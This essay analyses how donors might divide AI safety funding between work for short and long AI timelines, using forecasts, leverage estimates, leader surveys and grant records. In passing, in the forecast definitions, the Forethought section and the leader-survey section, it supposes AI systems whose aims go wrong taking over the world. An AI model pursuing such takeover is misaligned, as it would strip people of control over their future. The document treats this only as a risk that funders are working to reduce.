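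If most donors behave like the students who voted on the bike workshop, they give more or less honestly. Simnegar's warning about being outweighed by gap-fillers is then a weak reason to become one. Kaufman's complaint becomes stronger, because a few gap-fillers can then pull the field towards their own ideal without resistance.

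## How the ideal split is set, by calculation and by survey

The experimenters gave the students in Karlsruhe and Milan an ideal split, but a donor has to find her own. She can calculate it from forecasts and estimates of leverage, or ask people who know the field. Both methods rely heavily on judgment, though the calculation at least shows where it comes in.

### Probability times leverage

The formula for logarithmic returns works for any number of periods. You multiply each period's probability by its leverage, then scale the results so that they add up to 100%.

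tlevin, in *Why you might want to DIAL in to short timelines*, works through an example with four periods. Instead of the probability that AI arrives in a period, tlevin uses the share of the important decisions about AI that people will make in it. Many of those decisions come after AI becomes powerful, so the shares lean later than a forecast of AI's abilities. For instance, tlevin takes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to give a 50% chance that AI fully automates AI research and development by March 2031. Yet Greenblatt puts 60% of the decision importance after 2032.

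| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Product | Ideal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

The period before 2029 has the smallest share at the start of the calculation and the largest at the end. tlevin gives two reasons for its high leverage, both taken from Greenblatt. If AI comes later, many more people, including world leaders, will probably be working on the problem. If it comes soon, people can aim their work at companies, techniques and politicians they already know about.

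tlevin's own use for these figures is a career choice. Suppose a master's degree takes up 2027 and 2028 and makes someone 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. On decision importance alone, starting work immediately scores 60 (15 + 25 + 20) and taking the degree scores 63 (1.4 × 45), so the degree narrowly wins. With leverage included, starting immediately wins by 87 to 61.

The ideal split therefore depends mostly on the multipliers, which tlevin says may be totally wrong. They are crudely adapted from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. Halving the first multiplier and doubling the last changes the four ideal shares to 24%, 27%, 21% and 28%, which is close to an even split.

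Leverage is also easy to misjudge. The formula compares how much good each side's money would do if both sides had the same amount, but people who know the field may instead compare the next dollar at today's spending, which already reflects how crowded each side is. In the invented field with $150 million on the short side and $50 million on the long side, someone might judge that the next short-timeline dollar would do three times as much good in its scenario as the next long-timeline dollar would in its own. With logarithmic returns, the leverage in the formula should then be 9 to 1. Using 3 to 1 would make the short side's ideal share too small.

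### One split under three forecasts

The other input is a forecast, and respectable forecasts differ by decades. Ord's essay for Forethought gives a personal median of 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, and reports a median of 2030 for Kokotajlo's distribution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed an expert panel in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100 and, if it does come by then, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, said 2047.

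| Forecast | What has to happen | Median | Range | Chance by about the end of 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80%: 2027 to after 2050 | At least 76% |
| Ord | AI could take over the world if its aims went wrong, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 80%: 3 to 100 years | 50% |
| Expert panel | Most of the panel agrees that affordable AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | 50%: 2039 to 2065 | About 20% |

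Some figures in the last column are calculated from other estimates. Kokotajlo's 76% is the sum of the probabilities for the three presidential terms through January 2037. The panel's 20% is its 80% chance of AGI this century multiplied by its 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2039 if it arrives this century.

Different definitions explain some of the spread, but most of the disagreement seems to be real. The panel's version has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour and convince most of the panel, all of which could take years after the technology exists. But the panel's bar is lower than Kokotajlo's in one respect, because the panel compares AI with professionals at the 90th percentile rather than with the very best.

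If short timelines mean AI arriving by the end of 2038, and short-timeline work has twice the leverage, the same calculation gives very different ideal splits for two of these forecasts. Kokotajlo's forecast gives 76 × 2 = 152 for the short side and 24 for the long side, a split of 86/14. The panel's gives 20 × 2 = 40 for the short side and 80 for the long side, or 33/67. In the $200 million field, short-timeline work is $23 million below its ideal under Kokotajlo's forecast, while long-timeline work is $83 million below its ideal under the panel's. Which side gets a donor's whole gift therefore depends on which forecast she believes.

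The table gives the ideal split for several levels of leverage. The last column gives the leverage at which the field's actual 75/25 split would be ideal. The short side is underfunded if leverage is above that figure, and the long side is underfunded if it is below.

| Forecast | Equal leverage | Short side 2× | Short side 3× | Break-even leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 76/24 | 86/14 | 90/10 | 0.95 |
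| Ord | 50/50 | 67/33 | 75/25 | 3 |
| Expert panel | 20/80 | 33/67 | 43/57 | 12 |

The break-even figure is the odds in the actual split (75 to 25, or 3) divided by the odds in the forecast. On average, tlevin's multipliers are 4.5 times as high before the end of 2036 as after it, which is enough to favour the short side under Ord's forecast but far from enough under the panel's. If returns diminish as slowly as on the GiveWell curve, all three break-even figures fall by about half.

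The ideal split also depends on the date that divides short timelines from long ones. With equal leverage, Kokotajlo's forecast puts the short side's ideal share at 28% if the dividing date is January 2029, 63% if it is January 2033 and 76% if it is January 2037. No date is the right one, but a donor has to use the same date when she estimates the actual split, or comparing the two splits will be meaningless.

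Forecasts also change faster than grants can. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI is 2027 from 2022 until early 2025, then 2028, and 2030 by November 2025. His forecasts then moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

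The distribution Ord reports is also out of date. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave a 35–65% chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. Their main reason was an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. If work aimed at the current presidential term has three times the leverage of all later work, its ideal share rises from 54% under the distribution Ord reports to at least 62%, and possibly 85% or more, under the new figures.

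A donor who followed Kokotajlo would therefore have moved her ideal split towards long-timeline work in 2025 and back in 2026. Changing course each year is reasonable for someone choosing this month's gift, but nobody can run a ten-year research programme that way.

### What leverage depends on

Forethought made the most detailed attempt to estimate leverage. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, who wrote the note, compare scenarios in which AI research and development is fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. They separate two ways of doing good:

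- Work against AI takeover is worth the cut in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover.
- Work on making the future better is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

So leverage depends on how well other people handle other problems. Preventing an AI takeover in 2027 achieves less if a small group is likely to seize power afterward.

To estimate the value of a future without takeover, each author multiplied four probabilities: that the world avoids an extreme concentration of power, that it avoids other catastrophes, that people with good enough values have influence, and that society then reasons from those values to good decisions.

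| Value of a future without AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16.) Taylor and MacAskill differ by a factor of about four in how good they expect the future to be, but that doesn't affect the comparison between dates, where they are much closer. Taylor values a future without takeover about 1.3 times as highly on 2035 timelines as on 2027 ones, and MacAskill about 1.5 times.

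These ratios show how much more leverage resources need on 2027 timelines than on 2035 timelines to do more good there. If a project would cut takeover risk by one percentage point on 2035 timelines, the same resources would have to cut it by more than 1.3 or 1.5 points on 2027 timelines. Taylor and MacAskill think researchers and policymakers who already know the field well can plausibly achieve this, and advise them to concentrate on short timelines.

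They advise funders to concentrate on timelines closer to 2035. If AI comes in 2027, they expect the field to be short of skilled people rather than money, because new organisations and researchers take time to get going. With eight more years, funders could build up projects gradually and perhaps pay for large amounts of AI labour. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and at that rate its resources would be two to six times as large after eight years. For work on making the future better, they tentatively recommend even later timelines, such as 2045.

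The advice to funders rests partly on Taylor and MacAskill's doubt that the field could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars on short timelines. That doubt should change the decision of someone giving $5,000 only if large funders have already paid for most of the good short-timeline projects. She also has to pick a date that divides short timelines from long ones before she can use the advice to choose between them, since 2035 counts as short if that date is 2038 and long if it is 2033.

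The values for 2045 are low mainly because Forethought expects China to have more influence by then. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage at about 10% on 2027 timelines and 50% on 2045 ones. One reader objected that this premise was almost entirely unexplained. Forethought does give reasons, including China's progress towards making its own advanced chips and its ability to expand industrial production quickly, but the numbers are guesses. A donor who thinks America will keep its lead should value the later scenarios more highly.

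Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, lists considerations without attaching numbers. Four favour acting on short timelines:

- Few people will have time to work on the problem, so each one counts for more.
- It is easier to predict how AI will develop and who will control it.
- If the overall risk of catastrophe is low, much of it probably lies in the scenarios where AI comes unusually soon.
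- People who prepare for short timelines can change plans if AI is slow to arrive, while those who prepare for long ones may have no time to switch.

On the other side, many people in the field are early in their careers and will have more influence later. Some work, such as building a movement or negotiating a treaty, has to happen in stages that nobody can rush. Advocates of AI regulation may find a later American government more receptive than the Trump administration. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may expect humanity to survive mostly in late scenarios, and so may do more good by preparing for those. The best possible futures may also take longer to prepare for.

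Some of these points are about careers and have little to do with money. For example, a donor doesn't become more senior by waiting. Delaney also thinks people with the same forecasts should specialise differently, with staff at AI companies concentrating on very short timelines and school pupils on longer ones.

The two points about catastrophe are compatible because both follow from a common model in which success rises with effort along an S-shaped logistic curve. If the chance of success is p, a little more effort raises it by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 50%. An optimist might put the chance of success at 60% if AI comes early and 95% if it comes late. Extra effort then does about five times as much good in the early case (0.24 against 0.0475). For a pessimist who puts the chances at 5% and 50%, extra effort does about five times as much good in the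 late case. Two donors who agree about when AI will come can therefore have opposite ideal splits because they disagree about how dangerous it is.

Delaney found it hard to know what the considerations imply overall. A reader liked the framework but wanted it to match specific actions with specific timelines, which would be more useful to a donor choosing between projects.

Another reader thought the most relevant argument was that long-timeline work can wait, since little is lost by doing it later if timelines turn out to be long. This seems wrong for new research fields, whose growth depends on an early start. The argument works better for money, which funders can save.

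*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a model to tentatively conclude that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate at the time was at most 3%. An extension of the model suggests that it is worse to be wrongly confident in medium timelines than in short ones. Correcting the first mistake raised the value of the spending by 40%, and correcting the second raised it by 20%. The figures predate ChatGPT and depend heavily on the modellers' guesses.

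Saving affects the ideal split because this year's grants don't include money that funders keep for later. Suppose the funders in the invented field also set aside $50 million for long-timeline work in the 2030s. A donor whose ideal is 60/40 sees a gap if they count only grants, which are split 75/25, but adding the savings brings the split to 60/40.

### Asking people in the field

A group can skip the calculation and say what it thinks the split should be. 80,000 Hours did this when it offered a rough ideal allocation for the effective altruism community. It gave 63% to the top few problem areas, 12% to research into which problems matter most, 15% to neglected areas that might become top priorities and 10% to areas with a high probability of success. These numbers are unstable, and 80,000 Hours admits that it assumed every area can absorb a similar amount. If returns diminish faster in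 one area, its share should be smaller, and if people disagree about priorities, the money should be spread more widely.

None of these categories is a timeline, so a donor can't use the allocation to decide how to divide AI safety money. It is more useful as an example of how rough such figures are, even when they come from people who have thought about them a lot.

80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) compared an ideal allocation with the actual one. The ideal came from people at the 2020 EA Coordination Forum, a meeting of community leaders. They wanted 28% of resources to go to AI and 9% to global poverty, while the estimated actual shares were 13% and 30%.

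To combine money and labour, 80,000 Hours valued a year of work at $100,000 and said that this could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. For values between $10,000 and $1 million, AI's actual share is between 10% and 17%, always below the leaders' ideal. Global poverty's share ranges from 42% down to about 11%, which is barely above its 9% ideal. The gap is therefore clear for AI but doubtful for global poverty. 80,000 Hours thought that comparing specific opportunities was probably more important than working from the top down.

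The closest thing to a recent survey of AI safety leaders is one the Centre for Effective Altruism ran in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security. The summit is a small meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers working on AI safety and other existential risks. The Centre published the answers of the 59 attendees who agreed to share them.

The leaders who attended gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median was 2033, and half the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Several said they gave later dates because the definition includes physical jobs. The leaders still expect this broader automation well before the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect a narrower kind.

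They also rated whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks and fields "on the current margin", from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, had the highest average, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more of it. Work on better futures averaged +0.51, and work on takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose aims have gone wrong) averaged −0.14.

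Within that last average, people whose median date was 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI takeover, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. This fits Forethought's view that takeover is less likely if AI comes later. People with later dates also tended to see less existential risk overall, though the correlation was weak (−0.25).

These survey answers give a small donor a direction on risks, but not a split between timelines. Nobody asked attendees how much should go to work for 2028 or for 2040, and their answers about risks don't imply a timeline. Misaligned AI takeover, for example, is a risk on any timeline, and work against it includes both safety tests for next year's models and basic research that may take a decade. The answers also give no percentages, but a small donor can manage without them.

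One critic thought the organisers had selected attendees who already shared a set of views, and that the group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Widely read memos by prominent people had also promoted AI-enabled human takeover as a priority before the survey. Presenting the result as a consensus of the field's leaders would then mostly give more weight to views that were already prominent.

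The organiser who replied agreed that the event selected for people focused on existential risk, and that some had read the memos before answering. But the organiser thought many had probably answered first, and that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent. The organiser thought the influence was real but smaller than the critic suggested.

One commenter named five schools of thought that the invitations might have missed, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee judged that about half of them were decently represented. Another commenter pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far away are less likely to become leaders or funders. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of respondents' median dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to after 2120. The difference in spread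 is very large, though that survey is old and its milestone is stricter.

The same critic also found the resources question confusing. Suppose two attendees want the field to grow by half, with none of the new money going to work on misaligned AI takeover. One thinks in dollars and answers that spending on it should stay the same, while the other thinks in shares and answers "less". The average answer of −0.14 is close enough to zero that this ambiguity could change its sign. The organiser's reply didn't address the problem.

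### Who has the authority

A donor could use her own ideal split, as Simnegar recommends. Only she can say what she values, and even if she deferred to others, she would still have to choose between Kokotajlo and the panel. But few donors know enough to estimate leverage, and she could adjust the calculation's many numbers to justify almost any gift. She can guard against this by writing down her forecast, dividing date and leverage estimates before she looks at how the field spends its money.

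Leaders in the field know much more about leverage. They have seen which projects fail for lack of money and which for lack of people. 80,000 Hours also found that leaders' answers in 2019 were similar to those of Effective Altruism Forum readers, which is some evidence that leaders' priorities aren't eccentric. But the same ideas attracted both groups. Leaders also have a stake in the answer, because many of them run organisations that need funding.

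Outside forecasters have less of a stake and make predictions that can be scored, but their recent scores on AI are poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

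The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has had the same problem. In spring 2026, its median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a model had reached 3.1 hours.

This is a good reason to move the panel's date of 2050 earlier, but not to discard it. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP and employment by now, and Ord's definition of transformative AI depends on effects of that size. Forecasters also supply only half of the calculation, because even a perfect forecast of dates doesn't measure leverage.

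Large funders have staff who can estimate both halves, and they see applications that nobody else does. But a funder that provides most of the field's money will already have divided it roughly as it thinks best, so donors who adopt its ideal will find little to correct except what the funder can't or won't pay for itself. 80,000 Hours, whose largest funder in 2023 was Coefficient Giving, thinks effective altruism relies too much on that one source of money. A funder's ideal is most useful to other donors when the funder publishes it separately from its grants and explains which gaps it would like others to fill.

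Nobody is the best judge of every input, so it makes sense to take the dates from several forecasters, the leverage from people who do the work, and the values from the donor. In the invented field, averaging the three forecasts (and ignoring their different definitions) gives a 49% chance that AI arrives by the end of 2038, which puts the break-even leverage just over 3. tlevin's figures are above that, but a donor who gives more weight to Delaney's points for long timelines could easily get a figure below it. If she can't tell which is right, she doesn't know which side is short of money, and should choose between projects on their quality.

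## What funding records show about the actual split

A donor who has chosen an ideal split still has to compare it with the actual one. Two writers who have looked at the field disagree about which side is short of money, and neither measured it.

In the essay for Forethought, Ord suspects that the field neglects later AI arrival dates by doing too little work that needs five or more years to produce results. Ord thinks people working on AI risk already hedge strongly against AI arriving early, and may even be betting on it. Ord bases this on seeing many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, but isn't sure, because "it is hard to know the full portfolio of work".

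Michael Dickens takes the opposite view in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, a report that the research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned. According to its summary, which Rethink Priorities drafted and Dickens edited, much current work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, while forecasts give a 25–75% chance that it arrives within five to ten years. Dickens wants more work that could pay off quickly, such as talking to policymakers and drafting legislation. The report relies on a general sense that technical research gets much more money than policy and advocacy, and Dickens acknowledges making no serious attempt to estimate the amounts.

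Ord and Dickens could both be right, since the field could have too much work that pays off after 15 years and too little that takes between five and 15. But they seem to disagree about what counts as slow. Ord's list of slow work includes foundational research, while Dickens treats research more broadly as suited to long timelines and contrasts it with advocacy. A study of how today's models behave could therefore count as short-timeline work for Ord and long-timeline work for Dickens.

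Delaney remarked that it could be interesting to analyse how much of the field's effort goes towards different timelines. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis since. But there are now good records of who funds whom, and they show how far a donor could get by doing the analysis herself.

### How much money there is

McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) cites earlier estimates that put the field's funding at only about $9 million in 2017 and $40 million in 2019. The most complete recent figures are in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, a platform where people fund projects in public, compiled them from funders' own statements and its best guesses, and last updated them on 1 November.

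| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |

The totals include some money twice. For example, Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that is also one of the seven smaller funders. Manifund doesn't think the overlap changes the overall picture.

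Some of the 2026 figures are also uncertain. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that includes model safety but also biological and cyber defence. By November it hadn't published a list of the grants.

The field's funding has roughly tripled in a year. About 70% of the 2026 money is new, so even the exact split for 2025 would be a poor guide to the split in 2026.

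Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the 2025 total and is expected to provide 54% in 2026, so the field's split depends mainly on how it divides its grants. Figures for its 2025 grants vary with what they include. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by the head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking, reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024. Manifund's $409 million adds up the public grant lists of two Coefficient Giving funds, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, written for fellowship applicants, puts the technical team's grants alone at more than $150 million.

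These categories don't sort grants by AI timeline. Coefficient Giving organises most of its AI teams by theme and says they hedge across different timelines. The one exception is a team that Claire Zabel started in 2025. According to her staff profile, its job is to find and carry out projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon. The September announcement doesn't give the team's budget, which wouldn't show how funding splits by timeline anyway, because the thematic teams also fund work that helps if AI comes soon.

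### What a donor could look up

Manifund has also built a public database called Trace. *Announcing Trace* reports that at launch it covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders. Users can break the money down by funder, recipient or cause area. Manifund (2026) warns that AI assigned most of the cause tags and that some may be wrong. Anyone can download the data, so a donor could also have an AI tag the grants by timeline, if she could specify the criteria.

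She would still miss a lot of the money. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's two public lists contained $287 million in grants for 2026, less than a third of the billion-plus it expects to commit. The lists left out Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution. Trace estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which tries to fill urgent gaps quickly, has given away $47 million in total, but it can identify the grants behind only 9% of that.

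The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is much more open. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists recipients and amounts for a round worth $34.33 million, but gives the purpose of each grant as "general support", sometimes of a named team or project. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* therefore used 89 organisations' websites to assign each organisation to one or two causes. About 86% of the money went to AI. Sorting the same organisations by timeline would take more judgment, since their websites usually mention AI but rarely the year by which the work has to succeed.

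### Whose money counts

Before sorting grants, a donor has to decide which ones belong to the field. A commenter on Simnegar's post was considering projects to safeguard democracy for their effect on the long-term future. This area looked massively underfunded within effective altruism, where hardly anyone worked on it, but large and well funded in the world as a whole.

Simnegar agreed that in theory everyone's money should count, but defended counting only effective altruist funding because the figures are easier to find and other spending may have a negligible effect by comparison. The commenter partly agreed, since people who care about the long term might fund different parts of the problem than others do, but noted that the boundary of effective altruism is vague. In animal advocacy, a looser definition of who belongs could plausibly double the total.

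AI safety has the same problem. The leaders who met in February wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, and an ordinary democracy charity might help with that. Funders' labels don't settle which grants count as AI safety. The Packard Foundation gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists to reduce the risks from AI. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the first grant under "Special Initiatives" and the second under democracy, rights and governance. A donor who searched the foundation's funding areas for AI safety would miss both.

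Spending by AI companies is a bigger complication. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that four of them spent $32 million a year on safety, with a range of $19 million to $54 million, by multiplying the number of safety staff by what each one costs. The three main charitable funders it covers gave about $80 million in 2023. If that money were split evenly between short and long timelines, and the companies' teams worked only on the next few models, including the companies would raise the short side's share from 50% to 64%.

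The company estimate is far out of date, since it assumes Anthropic has 164 employees. But the direction of the effect is probably still right, because a company has strong reasons to work on the models it is about to sell.

Governments also fund the field. In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce, more than twice what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year. Some government programmes mix public and private money. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and two of the charitable funders in its bulletin among the backers of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million.

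For a donor trying to fill gaps, the best test of whether to count spending is whether it covers work she would otherwise want to fund. If a company already runs good safety tests on its next model, a charity's version of the same tests is worth less, whoever paid for the first one. At least some company and government spending should therefore count. A donor who leaves it out because she can't find the figures is likely to underestimate how much money the underfunded side already has.

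### Counting people instead of dollars

Labour may be split differently from money. McAleese puts the cost of a safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic at about $600,000 a year, while 80,000 Hours valued a year of work at $100,000. If 100 people at those companies did short-timeline work and 100 academics did long-timeline work for $100,000 each, labour would be split evenly, but 86% of the money would go to short-timeline work.

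Dickens's report includes one of the few headcounts, Jason Green-Lowe's estimate from LinkedIn profiles that three times as many people research AI governance as advocate for it. The report's summary also mentions quick estimates that funding for putting safety ideas into practice is less than 10% of funding for research. These figures don't establish that advocates' share of the money is smaller than their share of the labour, because the funding estimates include technical research and the headcount doesn't.

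If the long side is short of people rather than money, a small donor's gift helps only if it brings people in. Coefficient Giving says that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff time is the main limit on its impact.

### Why a grant doesn't have a date on it

Delaney thinks American policy work matters on nearly all timelines, and Coefficient Giving's head of AI grantmaking thinks most of the organization's work is worth doing even if timelines are long. A donor could create a third category for work that is useful on both short and long timelines, but that category might contain most of the money. The donor would then have to choose between the short and long sides based only on the remaining funding.

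Other grants pay for several things at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced money for both research and fieldbuilding from funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The research could go on the short side and the fieldbuilding on the long side, but the headline total doesn't show how much went to each.

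A funder's reasons don't settle the matter either. Coefficient Giving is spending faster partly because the head of its AI grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner. It is also preparing organisations to use a possible wave of new donations well, and much of its money goes to training people and starting new groups, which Ord counts as slow work. A grant can be urgent because organisations take years to grow, even if the funder isn't sure that transformative AI is only years away.

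### Six grants sorted twice

Coefficient Giving recently announced $160 million for Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, which does research on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend. It also announced more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Kairos, which supports university groups and other efforts to bring people into the field, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. BlueDot Impact got $25.6 million for three years in 2025.

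Here are two rules for sorting them:

- **Kind of work.** A grant is long-timeline if its main purpose is on Ord's list of work that takes years to pay off, which includes founding a field or organisation, building a community, foundational research, career changes and training students. Otherwise it is short-timeline.
- **Readiness.** A grant is short-timeline if the recipient was already doing the work that the grant pays for, since more money could then bring results within a year or two. It is long-timeline if somebody has to build the organisation first.

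The first rule looks at when the benefits come in full, and the second at when they start.

| Recipient | Amount | By kind of work | By readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160m | Long | Long |
| Redwood Research | $70m | Short | Short |
| Epoch AI | $68m | Short | Short |
| Kairos | $50m | Long | Short |
| BlueDot Impact | $25.6m | Long | Short |
| Tsimerman's institute | $10m | Long | Long |
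| Short/long split | $383.6m | 36/64 | 56/44 |

A donor whose ideal split is 50/50 would give to the short side under the first rule and to the long side under the second, because the two rules classify Kairos and BlueDot differently. Both organizations train people or help them into the field. That work may take years to have its full effect, but both were already doing it when they got the money.

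Even the entry for Resolution is debatable. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 from Manifund's grantmakers in 2023, has merged with Resolution. If the merger makes Resolution an existing organisation, the readiness rule gives a split of 97/3, and nearly every donor would then think the long side was underfunded.

Applying Dickens's contrast between research and advocacy strictly would give the opposite result, with all six grants on the long side, because none is mainly for advocacy. Most of this money also goes to slow work by Ord's own list, which is evidence against Ord's suspicion that the field neglects such work. The evidence is weak, because funders and recipients chose to publicise these grants, and a new organisation is more newsworthy than another year of support for an old one.

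The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round is more reassuring. One of its ten largest recommendations was for biosecurity. The other nine, worth $11.5 million, were all for existing organisations, so the readiness rule counts all of that money as short-timeline. The kind-of-work rule counts three of the nine as long-timeline: Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong; PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other disciplines into the field; and the Tarbell Center, which trains journalists to cover AI. These three account for 27% of the money, so the split between short and long is 73/27. FAR.AI does both research and fieldbuilding, and counting it as long-timeline would make the split 65/35.

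A donor who wants a 50/50 split would therefore see a gap on the long side under either rule. She can trust that result more than one that depends on which rule she picked, although it covers only these nine grants. A donor who wants an 80/20 split would still get opposite answers from the two rules.

The smaller funders also have little effect on the total. Adding the nine grants to Coefficient Giving's six changes the combined split by only about one percentage point under either rule. Resolution's grant alone is more than four times the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole 2025 round. Moving it from the long side to the short side would shift the split of the $1.85 billion expected in 2026 by about nine points.

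A donor estimating the actual split should therefore start with the few largest grants and sort each under both rules. She could also ask the recipients when they expect the work to pay off. Coefficient Giving could collect this information far more easily by having its grantmakers record, for each grant, the year by which they expect most of the benefit. It provides more than half of the money, so those dates would reveal more about the field's split than all the smaller funders' records combined.

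## What donors, funders and researchers report from practice

A donor who can't sort the field's grants by timeline can still see when a large funder leaves an area. In June 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announced that it was leaving a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme.

Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, which advised Good Ventures on its grants, shared Good Ventures' announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). The announcement didn't name the areas losing funding. In the comments, a small donor asked for a list so that other funders could see which areas were now short of money. Another commenter could name only those they had heard about, which were wild animals, invertebrates, gene editing and digital minds (whether AI systems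 could matter morally).

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Ben Todd put together a list for AI safety after serving as one of twelve recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 grant round. Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of the philanthropic money in the field. By Todd's account, it had stopped funding several kinds of work:

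- many think tanks on the American right, including the Foundation for American Innovation
- work on problems that would remain even if alignment succeeded, such as the treatment of digital minds and how to regulate explosive economic growth
- LessWrong, Lightcone Infrastructure and other parts of the rationality community
- outreach to high-school students

Other organisations were short of money for different reasons. Many think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Political campaigns couldn't take money from foundations. Technical safety groups probably got too little partly because Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire grantmakers who could assess them. Some applicants had fallen below Open Philanthropy's bar, which is the only one of these reasons that is evidence against a project.

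Todd guessed that many of the affected organisations could reach only about 25% of the field's philanthropic money and had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other applicants to get funded. That range includes the factor of two from the invented field with a 75/25 split. If an area's funding fell by three quarters, logarithmic returns would make the next dollar there worth four times as much. Todd's figure may be lower because the remaining donors gave these areas more than a proportional share of their money.

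The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to give $5–15 million in the round and ended up giving more than $19 million. Todd thought this still left gaps. The fund then published a list of what it would have supported with another $5 million or $10 million. Its recommenders had already scored how much good further money would do at each applicant, so it could rerun the allocation with a larger budget. These are some of the results in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024):

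| Organisation | Extra grant if the round had $5m more | Extra grant if the round had $10m more |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $320,000 | $640,000 |
| MATS | $220,000 | $440,000 |
| SecureBio (two entries) | $0 | $210,000 |
| METR | $0 | $120,000 |

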